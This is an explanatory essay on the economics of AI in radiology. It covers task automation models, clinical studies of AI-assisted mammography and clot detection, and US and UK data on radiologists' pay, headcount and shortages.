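
| Software's quality on each task | Output if a human does the last task | Output if software does all three | What the human adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If no software can do the last task, output without the human is zero, so the human adds everything in the second column. Each improvement in the software then makes the human more valuable. If software can do the last task, the human's value rises a little at first and then falls to zero.

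Rising pay is therefore weak evidence that a job is safe, because pay can rise in both cases until shortly before the last task can be automated. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds the same reversal in a model of the whole economy, where automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the remaining steps, but automating every step lowers demand for human work.

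Employers also gain most from automating the last task in a job. Imas imagines a tool that costs $10 million to install. It saves some time if workers still have 19 other tasks to do, but it saves the whole wage if it does the only task left. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, who mostly drive, than about management consultants, who do seven or eight different things. Radiologists also do many tasks, but they earn an average of $571,000 a year, so hospitals would save an unusually large wage by replacing them.

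### The cost of the last stretch of accuracy

Full automation may cost more than it saves. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that more data, longer training and larger models make AI more accurate, but with diminishing gains. Near-perfect accuracy can therefore be very expensive even when good accuracy is cheap. To minimize costs, an employer should stop improving the software once the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves, and pay people to do the rest.

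The researchers use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate how much labour software of a given accuracy saves. They assume that human time falls in proportion to the uncertainty the software removes, based on experiments in which people took longer to choose as uncertainty rose. A scan that could show any of 500 equally likely conditions has an entropy of ln 500, or 6.2. If software narrows the list to five equally likely conditions, the entropy falls to ln 5, or 1.6. Under the researchers' assumption, a radiologist then needs about 74 percent less time to find the right one.

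Li and colleagues then compared small and medium-sized systems for recognizing images. The medium-sized system had four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large. It raised the share of human work saved from 80 to 91 percent on a task with two possible answers, and from 35 to 75 percent on a task with 500.

They applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the American economy. If every firm had to develop its own system, full automation would make sense for only 2.4 percent of the pay that goes to the work such systems could do, and partial automation for another 8.4 percent. The remaining 89 percent would not be worth automating. But if one system could serve the whole economy, full automation would make sense for 95.8 percent of that pay.

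Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only where firms can't share the cost of a system. Hospitals seem able to share the cost of radiology software, since a company can develop a program once and sell it to hundreds of them. Even where partial automation is the better choice in the model, little human work may remain. When systems serve whole industries, those that only partly automate a task still take over 93 percent of it on average.

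The model also holds the amount of work fixed and leaves out the value of better results, so partial automation always reduces human hours. The model can explain why a hospital would keep some radiologists, but not why it would want more of them or pay them more.

### Whether jobs divide into tasks

All these models start with a list of tasks, but the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that a list can describe a job. In a 2025 post reproduced in Second Thoughts' *Short Takes #2*, he observes that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and are growing in number, although he knows of no identified task they do better than AI. He credits the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell with the idea that the hardest parts of a job may be at the boundaries between tasks, which precise task definitions leave out. He says most people would deny that their own job is just a set of separate tasks,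 but find this plausible for jobs they know less well.

Other reasons could explain why radiologists have kept their jobs. The O*NET list includes biopsies guided by live images, sedation and physical examinations, none of which image-reading software can do. Adoption was also less enthusiastic than Narayanan suggests, if only 48 percent of radiologists used any AI in 2024. Second Thoughts considers limited adoption the most likely explanation, ahead of human strengths that no study has identified, regulation, and the Jevons effect.

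Narayanan's objection weakens the three-task example, though. The example assumes that when software takes over the reading, it frees all the time the radiologist spent on it. But Wachter's chest radiologist needed to know the patient to interpret a smudge on an X-ray. If radiologists must still look up the patient's history and check the software's answer against it, they save much less time.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) calls a job a weak bundle if an employer can cheaply separate the tasks AI can do from the rest, and a strong bundle if it can't. AI takes over tasks in a weak bundle, which shrinks the human job, but in a strong bundle it improves the work without replacing the person.

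Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* what can keep a job's tasks bundled together. Customers' needs may be unpredictable, so a routine request turns into a difficult one halfway through. Doing one task may make a person better at another. It may also be hard to tell whose mistake caused a bad result, so clients and regulators want one person to take responsibility.

Legal responsibility probably does more than talking to patients to keep a radiologist's tasks bundled together. Garicano gives the example of a radiologist who reads a scan better after talking to the patient and reviewing the clinical record. Princeton BCF, summarizing a talk on the same theory, also lists talking to patients among the tasks that make radiology a strong bundle. But radiologists spend almost no time talking to patients, by Langlotz's average, and hospitals that use remote radiologists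 already separate reading scans from much of the job.

When a task can be split off from a job and automated, the remaining work can become more valuable but support far fewer jobs, as happened with travel agents. Online booking took over the search for flights and hotels, and employment in the trade is now more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. But average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025, as the remaining agents moved into planning expensive trips.

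### Who gets the remaining work

A task that software can't do protects radiologists' jobs only if nobody cheaper can do it. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a family doctor, or even a social worker, might be better placed to advise a patient on what to do about a scan, and that experienced technologists could supervise the scanning.

Gans explains a theory by Autor and Neil Thompson of when automating part of a job makes the rest more valuable. If software removes the easier parts, fewer people are qualified for what remains, so pay can rise while employment falls. If it removes the parts that need the most training, more people can do the job, so employment can rise while pay falls. Reading scans takes years to learn. Software that marks the obviously normal ones would leave radiologists with harder work, but if software read the difficult ones, people with less training could do much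 of the remaining job.

Dranove and Garthwaite (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain*, compare medical specialties and suspect that radiologists and pathologists "have much to be concerned about", because both work mainly from images or samples that software can analyse directly. In one study they cite, radiologists missed 17 percent of hip fractures on their own and 9 percent when they relied on software. They missed 12 percent when they combined the software's answer with their own reading, so on that task their judgement made the result worse than relying on the software alone.

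Internists, who treat adults for a wide range of illnesses, earn most of their income from seeing patients. Even when a program makes the diagnosis, someone still has to ask about symptoms and notice how the patient answers, so better software can make a good interviewer more valuable. But Dranove and Garthwaite see no clear reason why the interviewer must be a physician. A nurse practitioner, a nurse with advanced training who can treat patients, might do it equally well. Nurse practitioners might not earn much more either, because their profession is easier to enter and higher pay would attract more people to it. Most of the gain could then go to patients, clinics or the owners of the software. The doctors most likely to gain are those who collect information that the software needs and few other people can get.

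Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that keeping the highest-paid job intact can eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated task. In radiology, for example, speech recognition replaced many of the typists who transcribed radiologists' reports, while the radiologists kept their jobs.

So far American radiologists' pay has gone up, contrary to what Dranove and Garthwaite feared. One reason may be the payment system, which they also describe. Medicare sets the fee for each medical service by multiplying a score by a dollar amount, and most private insurers base their fees on the same scores. If software makes reading a CT scan quicker, the fee doesn't fall unless officials revise the score.

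These fees also influence how radiologists use the time they save. The ten services that radiologists billed to Medicare most often in 2020 were all imaging tests or procedures, not advice to other doctors. X-rays (32 million) and CT scans (18.9 million) led the list. A radiologist with a free hour can earn more by reading extra scans than by talking to surgeons, even if the conversations would help patients more.

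## Does AI let radiologists read more scans?

There is good evidence that AI can save radiologists time in breast screening, because it can replace one of the two people who read each scan. Radiologists could spend the saved time on extra scans or on calls to surgeons. The evidence is much weaker in the rest of radiology, where a radiologist still reads every scan and now has to check the software's answer as well.

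### Computer-aided mammography

Radiologists had already used an earlier generation of such software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious spots on mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001. The radiologist looked at the images, then at the marks, and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes an experiment in which 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women who had all been told their screening was normal. Cancer was found in 31 of them before their next screening. The detection software made an average of 2.8 marks per woman and marked the mammograms of 82 percent of the women without cancer. With its help, the radiologists spotted the cancer in 42 percent of readings instead of 32 percent, but they also wanted to recall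 24 percent of the women without cancer instead of 17 percent.

Cancer is far rarer in ordinary screening, where radiologists find about six cases per 1,000 women. At the experiment's rate, radiologists would have to dismiss false marks on the scans of more than 800 healthy women to get help with those six cases.

The better detection did not carry over to everyday practice either. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites a study of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, in which radiologists caught 85.3 percent of cancers with CAD and 87.3 percent without it. False alarms were about equally common with and without CAD. A review of other studies, *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, found conflicting results on detection, and more recalls when a single reader added CAD.

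The review also found that one reader with CAD caught about as many cancers as two readers without it. That was of little use in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. In Europe, where two people usually read each one, it suggested that CAD could save time by replacing one of them, which newer AI has made practical.

### Time saved and time spent checking

Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that newer detection tools, like CAD, can slow radiology down because radiologists have to check every detection to find the false ones. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that AI gives him more decisions to make every day.

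Experiments have found different effects of AI on reading speed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27 percent. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for breast radiologists, describes an experiment in which AI made readers slightly more accurate but no faster. They took 146 seconds per case without AI and 149 with it.

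Hospital radiologists spend only 36 percent of their time interpreting images, so even the 27 percent reduction in reading time would free about 10 percent of their hours, and 11 percent more scans would fill those hours again. A remote radiologist who reads for 90 percent of the day would save 24 percent of their hours and need 32 percent more scans to fill them.

Software that drafts the report might save more time than software that marks scans for the radiologist to check. Rad AI sells a program that writes a report's closing summary from the radiologist's dictated findings. The company says it saves about an hour per nine-hour shift, according to Imaging Technology News. That is 11 percent of the shift, enough time to read 12.5 percent more scans. But this is the seller's own average, with no comparison group. A careful trial would also have to count the time radiologists spend correcting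 the drafts.

Rad AI's co-founder, Jeff Chang, says reporting used to take 75 to 80 percent of a radiologist's day. That estimate fits remote radiologists better than those in hospitals.

### Lung clots in one hospital system

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied AI in ordinary care rather than in an experiment. A large academic hospital system installed software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Eight sites began using it at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. The researchers collected 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, signed by 389 radiologists.

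When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an alert with the most important image. But it rarely changed the order in which radiologists read scans. For the median radiologist, 99.7 percent of alerts arrived after the scan was open, so the software mostly served as a check on a reading in progress.

The main results look like a large gain in productivity:

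- The number of scans was 16 percent higher in the period with AI, at 62,915 compared with 54,150.
- The average radiologist read 10.4 of these scans a month, up from 5.3.
- The time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours.

The study counted 309 radiologists before the AI period and 187 during it, a drop of about 40 percent. That is the drop we would expect if the two periods were equally long, because total scans rose 16 percent and scans per radiologist nearly doubled.

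But the period before AI lasted at least 7.4 years, and the period with AI between 2.2 and 5.2 years, depending on the site. Scans per year therefore rose by at least 65 percent, not 16 percent. Radiologists also had more time to come and go in the longer period, which inflates its headcount. The average radiologist was active for a total of 1.7 years in each period, so roughly 71 radiologists were reading these scans in a typical month before AI (309 × 1.7 / 7.4) and 61 afterwards (187 × 1.7 / 5.2), a fall of 14 percent. Some sites had the software for much less than 5.2 years, so the real fall was probably smaller, and there may have been none.

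Each radiologist read more of these scans mainly because there were many more to read. The monthly total had begun growing long before the software arrived, tripling from 300 in 2013 to 900 in 2020.

The doubling is also small compared with a radiologist's total workload. American radiologists read about 49 exams a day, so five extra lung scans a month add about a tenth of a day's work each month. A hospital could produce the same increase by changing who reads chest scans at night.

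The steady 3.6 hours is also a poor measure of reading speed, because it includes the waits for the scanner and in the queue. A radiologist who read each scan five minutes faster would shorten it by only about 2 percent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite a study of similar software in an emergency department, which found that reporting was no faster and stays were no shorter nine months after installation.

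All these figures compare the same hospitals before and after AI, so they can't separate the software's effect from other changes. For example, emergency patients went from 56 to 75 percent of the scans. The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3 to 5.1 percent of patients, more than chance would easily produce. The larger share of emergency patients may explain this rise. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to compare sites that had the software with those still waiting for it, which is possible because the sites started at different times.

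The study is more informative about how much radiologists trusted the software. They rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged in the first year, but only 12 percent in the second. They may have learned that it was usually right, or begun checking its findings less carefully. Either change could save time, but a less careful review would add less to the software's answer.

### Why a good second opinion may not help

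*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of AI by controlling what each radiologist saw. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists through remote-reading companies and gave them chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's estimate of the chance of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged their answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

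The software on its own was more accurate than 78 percent of the participating radiologists. Seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average, though seeing the clinical history did. Their answers moved towards the software's estimates, so they weren't ignoring it. The estimates made them more accurate when they were close to certain and less accurate when they were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the software's estimate too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

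Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, which raises the odds to 9 to 9, a 50 percent chance. The software also reports 50 percent, based on the same shadow. Its report adds no new evidence, so the chance is still 50 percent. But if the radiologist treats the report as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by nine again, they become 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance. Even if the radiologist gives the report only half weight, multiplying by three (the square root of nine), the chance comes out at 75 percent.

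In the researchers' model, the software would still improve the answer of a radiologist who only underweighted it, though by less than it could. Assisted readings can be worse than unassisted ones because radiologists count the same evidence twice.

They therefore recommend dividing the cases. The software would first estimate the chance of disease, and the hospital would use that estimate to decide who makes the diagnosis. Most cases would go either to the software alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its answer, and few would go to a radiologist with AI help. The software would save all of the reading time on the cases it handled alone, but only if regulators allowed this.

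The recommendation depends on radiologists continuing to make these mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would get the best diagnosis from a radiologist with AI help. Training might teach them to do this. Practice might too, since the radiologists reading lung scans changed their behaviour a great deal within two years. But the experiment used software published in 2019, and a much more accurate program would strengthen the case for letting the software decide alone.

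Average results also hide large differences between radiologists. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites an experiment with 140 radiologists in which some did markedly worse with AI than without it. Experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit. A hospital would have to test its own radiologists to find out which ones the software helps.

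### Breast screening with fewer readings

European screening programmes usually have two people read every mammogram. They can save time by dropping one of those readings, even if radiologists read no faster, and a person still looks at each scan.

The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomized trial within Sweden's national screening programme. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the trial involved 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. For half of them, software rated each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

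About 90 percent of the mammograms got one reading and the rest got two. That averages 1.1 readings per scan (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) instead of 2, a reduction of 45 percent, close to the 44 percent the trial measured. Nearly all the reduction came from dropping the second reading, so the trial doesn't show that radiologists read any faster.

Accuracy did not fall with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. False alarms affected 1.5 percent of women in both groups. A later analysis found 29 percent more cancers with AI, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. In the final results, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity,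 and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, cancers discovered between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group. This suggests that at least some of the extra cancers found at screening were clinically important.

Other programmes and studies report similar savings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a 33.5 percent saving in Denmark, where AI is in routine use. The last column of the table applies the volume condition, s / (1 − s), to each saving.

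| Country | How AI enters the reading | Fewer readings | Extra screening needed to keep reading hours level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, randomized trial | One reader for most scans, two for the riskiest | 44% | 79% |
| England, past mammograms | AI replaces the second reader | 46% | 85% |
| Denmark, routine use | AI-assisted reading | 34% | 50% |
| Scotland, simulation | AI replaces the second reader if it and the first see no cancer, and prompts some extra checks | up to 31% | up to 45% |

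Cheaper reading doesn't lengthen the list of women invited, so in these programmes AI is a substitute for radiologists' reading time.

Screening a wider age range would add some work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that recent guidelines also recommend screening from age 40 or 45 and up to 74. A programme that now covers ages 50 to 69 would include 50% more birth years if it expanded to ages 45 to 74, and 75% more if it started at 40. The largest expansion would use up most of the time saved. But a programme could make that change only once, and Sweden already screens women from 40 to 74.

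### How much of the saving survives

Replacing a reader with AI can create work elsewhere. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using Google's software as the second reader for mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. The study used past cases and did not affect anyone's care, although Beger and colleagues call it a trial. A pair of readers settled the case, a step known as arbitration, when the software and the first reader disagreed or, at one centre, whenever either wanted to recall the woman.

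The software could not handle 8.7 percent of the women, for example those with implants, so two people would still have to read their scans, which is why the saving was 46 percent instead of 50. Cases needing arbitration rose by 53 percent, from 3,449 to 5,283.

Arbitration takes longer than an ordinary reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* uses averages of 132 seconds and 25 seconds. Warren and colleagues assume a ratio of five to one and put the overall saving in reading time at 40 percent, but applying that ratio directly to their totals gives about 34 percent. With that smaller saving, screening would have to grow by 51 percent to fill the readers' time, instead of the 85 percent in the table.

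The arbitrators also dismissed much of what the software had found. Before arbitration, the software or the first reader had flagged 32 percent of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15 percent for two human readers. After arbitration, those figures fell to 9 and 6 percent. The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who turned out to have cancer. They had some reason to doubt it, because in 36 of the 84 cases the researchers could check, it had marked the wrong place.

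A Scottish study shows that the same software can add work or save it. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), two people still read the scans of 10,889 women, and AI then checked the scans they had passed as normal. It flagged 1,345 of these. Readers looked at them again, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers that the screening programme would otherwise have missed. Reading work rose by 6 percent. The 31 percent saving in the table comes from a simulation that keeps this extra check but uses AI to replace many of the second readings. The simulation assumes that one person settles each disputed case. If three people do, the saving falls to 19 percent. Hospitals therefore have to choose how much to use the software to find more cancers and how much to save time.

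Reading screening mammograms is also a small part of what breast radiologists do. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway's screening programme. Reading took up 6.5 person-years out of 70.7 radiologist positions, or 9 percent. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 person-years, or about 4.5 percent. The radiologists would then be as busy as before if their total work grew by less than 5 percent, but screening would have to double to fill the time on its own.

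A higher recall rate could erase the 4.5 percent saving. Norwegian radiologists spend 6.2 person-years a year examining recalled women, about an hour for each. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if the share of women recalled rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the extra examinations would take more time than AI had saved. On their assumptions, the saving would be gone at a recall rate of about 4.9 percent. The Swedish trial gives no reason to expect so large a rise, since the recall rate there went from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. The same proportional increase in Norway would take up about 0.6 of the 3.3 person-years saved.

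AI could reduce demand in this way without any radiologist losing a job. Warren and colleagues report that the United Kingdom has 30 percent fewer radiologists than it needs. In a country with such a shortage, AI would first reduce the number of vacancies. Gommers told AJMC that the time saved could let radiologists do other clinical work and might shorten patients' waits.

### Output per radiologist

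Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes a study in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* that covered more than 46 million exams at about 170 sites in 19 American states. The average radiologist read 49.1 exams a day in 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024, a rise of 0.6 percent, which may mean that AI was not yet saving radiologists much time. The number of exams grew by about 31 percent over the same period, and the practices handled the increase largely by adding radiologists, whose number rose by 24 percent.

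The average stayed flat, but many radiologists' daily volumes changed a lot. One quarter of the radiologists went from 56.6 exams a day to 73.9, while another quarter went from nearly 79 to 54. The study didn't track who used AI, so it can't show whether the software contributed to either change.

AI could save its users time and still leave the average flat, because too few radiologists were using it. Issue Number One reports that about 30 percent of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, after the study ended. If each of them read 10 percent more scans, the average for all radiologists would rise by 3 percent, or one and a half exams a day. Part-time work, a harder mix of patients or a change in which radiologists read which scans could easily hide a gain of that size. The average number of exams per radiologist did not rise much by early 2024, but newer AI that drafts reports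 had little time to affect it.

The amount of work per exam also varies. CT and MRI scanners now produce many more images per patient. *Burnout and Associated Risk Factors*, a study of radiology staff in Slovakia, cites research in which the number of images per radiologist rose nearly fourfold between 2009 and 2022 while the number of exams stayed fairly stable. Radiologists who still read 49 exams a day may therefore be reading more images, whether or not they use AI.

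Patients have been waiting longer for results. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports that the time from scan to report rose by 177 percent between 2014 and 2024. The figure comes from 2.9 million Medicare scans of outpatients, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). Turnaround times were largely flat until 2021, and 92 percent of the increase came over the next three years. Any time AI saved in those years was too little to stop the delays from growing.

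## Has AI caused the rise in demand for radiologists?

AI has probably done little so far to raise demand for radiologists. Demand has certainly risen, which pay and vacancies show better than the number of radiologists does, but most of the likely causes began before hospitals had much AI. American practices handled the growth in scanning mostly by hiring, and patients still waited longer for results.

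### The American job market

Medicare's enrolment files listed 30,723 radiologists in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023, a rise of 17.3 percent, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* gives a higher figure for 2023, 37,482, also from Medicare files. A Yale group used a federal database of health resources and found that the number rose 12 percent, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Because the population also grew, the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

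Training places have grown faster. The Yale group counted 1,090 in 2010 and 1,449 in 2025. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that programmes offered 1,478 places in diagnostic and interventional radiology combined in 2026, about 5 percent more than the year before, though fewer people applied. RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026) reports that 1,241 of these were in diagnostic radiology alone, up from 1,210 in 2025. Works in Progress gives 1,208 for 2025, evidently the same count with a small discrepancy. Programmes that take graduates straight from medical school still filled more than nine in ten of their places, according to figures in AuntMinnie (2026).

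Sources give two figures for radiologists' average pay in 2025, $520,000 and $571,000. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports the higher one, which comes from the medical news site Medscape and was 9 percent above the previous year's. Medscape's average a year earlier must therefore have been about $524,000, so the lower figure, for which Works in Progress names no survey, is probably from an earlier round of the same series. Works in Progress adds that $520,000 was 48 percent above the 2015 average. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so real pay rose by roughly a tenth, or by a fifth if the latest increase is included, which is much less than the dollar figures suggest.

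Vacancies are harder to count. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the recruiting site RadBoard.io found 7,469 active job postings for radiologists in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. The total is about one posting for every five radiologists. But *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* found only 1,930 on the job board of the American College of Radiology, the profession's main association. Hospitals and recruiters may advertise the same job in several places, so the larger number probably overstates the shortage. In a 2023 survey, 69 percent of radiologists called their organization understaffed, up from 67 percent a year earlier, according to Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*.

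The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by a modest 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations, GRASP Lab reports. A federal health agency expects the country to have 90 percent of the radiologists it needs in 2038, and 88 percent of the doctors it needs overall, according to the American College of Radiology. If AI had raised demand for radiologists in particular, we might expect their shortage to be worse than the average for doctors, but it is projected to be slightly milder.

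The College's Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute expects 20.9 percent more radiologists in 2055 if radiologists keep leaving at the rate seen since the pandemic and the number of training places doesn't change. It expects MRI use to rise by 17 percent and CT use by 25 percent over the same period, so the shortage would change little. Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* reports doubts within the profession about any 30-year forecast of this kind. One reason for doubt is that the imaging projection starts from 2022 rates of use and adds expected population changes. If scanning instead kept growing at nearly 5 percent a year, as it recently has in a large group of practices, it would roughly quadruple by 2055.

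### Britain's shortage and its hiring freezes

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which had replies from every radiology department in the National Health Service (NHS), puts the United Kingdom's shortfall at 32 percent, or 2,313 fewer full-time consultants than the College thinks safe care requires. The shortfall was 29 percent in 2024, and the College forecasts 40 percent by 2030. Its earlier forecast of 44 percent by 2025, reported in Clinical Services Journal's *NHS needs thousands more radiologists to keep patients safe*, was too high, although the College has since changed how it calculates the gap.

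A shortfall of this sort measures need, whereas labour demand depends on what hospitals will pay for, so a department can be short of radiologists without hiring any. In 2025, 38 percent of British radiology departments had a recruitment freeze, twice the share of the year before. One radiologist told the College that partial retirements had freed some hours, but the department could not get permission to advertise for someone to fill them.

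NHS radiology departments spent £362 million on outsourcing, overtime reading and temporary doctors in 2025, more than twice the 2021 figure and enough to pay over 3,000 consultants. About three in ten NHS radiologists also work part-time for companies that read scans remotely, so some hospitals are buying extra hours from doctors the NHS already employs. National scales largely fix consultants' salaries, so this spending is a better sign of rising demand than their pay.

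### Why pay shows demand better than headcount

When few people can enter an occupation, extra demand goes mostly into pay. Suppose hospitals want D percent more radiologist hours at current pay. Let ε be the percentage by which the hours on offer rise when pay goes up by one percent, and η the percentage by which the hours hospitals want fall. For small changes,

rise in pay ≈ D / (ε + η)

rise in hours ≈ ε·D / (ε + η)

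Suppose demand rises by 20 percent and η is 0.5. In a trade that people can join within months, ε might be 2, so pay would rise by 8 percent and hours by 16 percent. If entry is nearly closed and ε is 0.1, pay would rise by 33 percent and hours by only 3 percent. In that case, someone who looked only at employment would think that demand had hardly changed.

American radiology is closer to the second case. Medicare is a main funder of hospital training, and *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* explains that a 1997 law capped the number of training posts Medicare can fund at the 1996 level, so hospitals have to find other money for any extra posts. About 1,400 doctors start radiology training each year. If 2.5 percent of some 37,000 radiologists leave each year, about 900 depart and the workforce grows by around 500, or 1.3 percent, regardless of demand. Even 10 percent more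 training posts would add less than half a percent to the workforce each year, and only after five or six years of training.

Pay is an imperfect measure of demand, though, because it also rises when supply shrinks and because officials and insurers set the fee for a scan. Medicare's payments to doctors have fallen by 33 percent since 2000 after inflation, according to Radiology Business' *ACR says Medicare physician payments are unsustainable, urges congressional action*. For 2026, Medicare decided that doctors had become 2.5 percent more efficient and cut the scores used to set their fees by that amount, according to an economics adviser to the American College of Radiology. A rise of about 2 percent in the dollar amount per point offset most of the cut. Radiologists' incomes have still gone up. One likely reason is that CT and MRI, which earn more than X-rays, make up more of the work.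 Another is that hospitals short of staff can add to fees from their own funds.

### What each explanation predicts

Almost any explanation of the shortage predicts higher pay, so we can't use pay to determine which is right. The number of scans each radiologist reads and the timing of the shortage are more useful evidence.

| Explanation | Pay | Headcount | Scans per radiologist | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
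| AI speeds up reading, and doctors order more | Up | Up, as far as training allows | Up | Growth quickens as AI spreads |
| Older population, more cancer | Up | Up slowly | Flat, or up through overwork | Steady over decades |
| More scans per patient | Up | Up slowly | Flat, or up through overwork | Follows changes in medical practice |
| Too few training places | Up | Held down | Up through overwork, or longer waits | Since the late 1990s |
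| More radiologists leaving | Up | Down, or slower growth | Up through overwork, or longer waits | As departures rise |
| American record | Up | Up 17% in nine years | Nearly flat | Steady growth in scans, longer waits after 2021 |

The causes can also reinforce one another. For example, an ageing population raises pay more if training places are scarce, so the pay rise cannot be split into fixed shares for each cause.

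### Ageing and cancer

The ageing population, which radiologists usually name first, explains part of the rise in demand, but less than one might think. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the Neiman researchers expect CT use to grow by 25.1 percent over 30 years, with population growth contributing 17.1 percentage points and ageing 6.2. Population changes of all kinds would therefore add about 0.75 percent a year. Ageing may have contributed more in the past decade, when the large postwar generation was passing 65.

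Actual growth has been much faster, at least in the practices researchers have followed. In the study of 46 million exams at 170 American sites, the number of exams grew by almost 5 percent a year. At that rate, population changes would explain about a sixth of the growth. But those practices were probably growing faster than American radiology as a whole. Their number of radiologists rose by 24 percent in six years, compared with 17 percent nationally in nine years. Large practices were also absorbing small ones, and the average American practice grew from 9.7 radiologists in 2014 to 17.9 in 2023.

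If radiologists elsewhere also read a steady number of exams each day, national volume grew only about as fast as the workforce, at nearly 2 percent a year. Population changes would then account for around two fifths of that growth. Actual growth was probably in between, since the American College of Radiology says imaging has grown faster than the number of radiologists.

Cancer should add more to demand than the number of cases suggests, because doctors scan a patient at diagnosis and then repeatedly during and after treatment. Issue Number One mentions rising cancer rates as a cause of demand but gives no figures. Like ageing, cancer would increase demand steadily, so neither can easily explain why American waits were level until 2021 and then more than doubled.

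### More scans for each patient

English emergency departments provide the clearest evidence that doctors are scanning the same patients more. The number of CT scans they ordered doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while attendances per 100,000 people stayed stable, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. Emergency departments now order 34 percent of all CT scans in England, up from 25 percent in 2018/19. The College worries that doctors are using scans in place of a physical examination or a senior colleague's opinion.

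AI could in principle have encouraged this by making emergency scans quicker to read. But AI is not among the many reasons the College lists for rising demand, which include new screening programmes, revised treatment guidelines and doctors' growing reluctance to take risks. The trend is also not limited to countries with a particular approach to AI. *Long-term trends and projections of CT and MRI utilization* (Aguzzi, Iaccarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that CT and MRI use is rising across high-income countries and attributes part of the rise to ageing.

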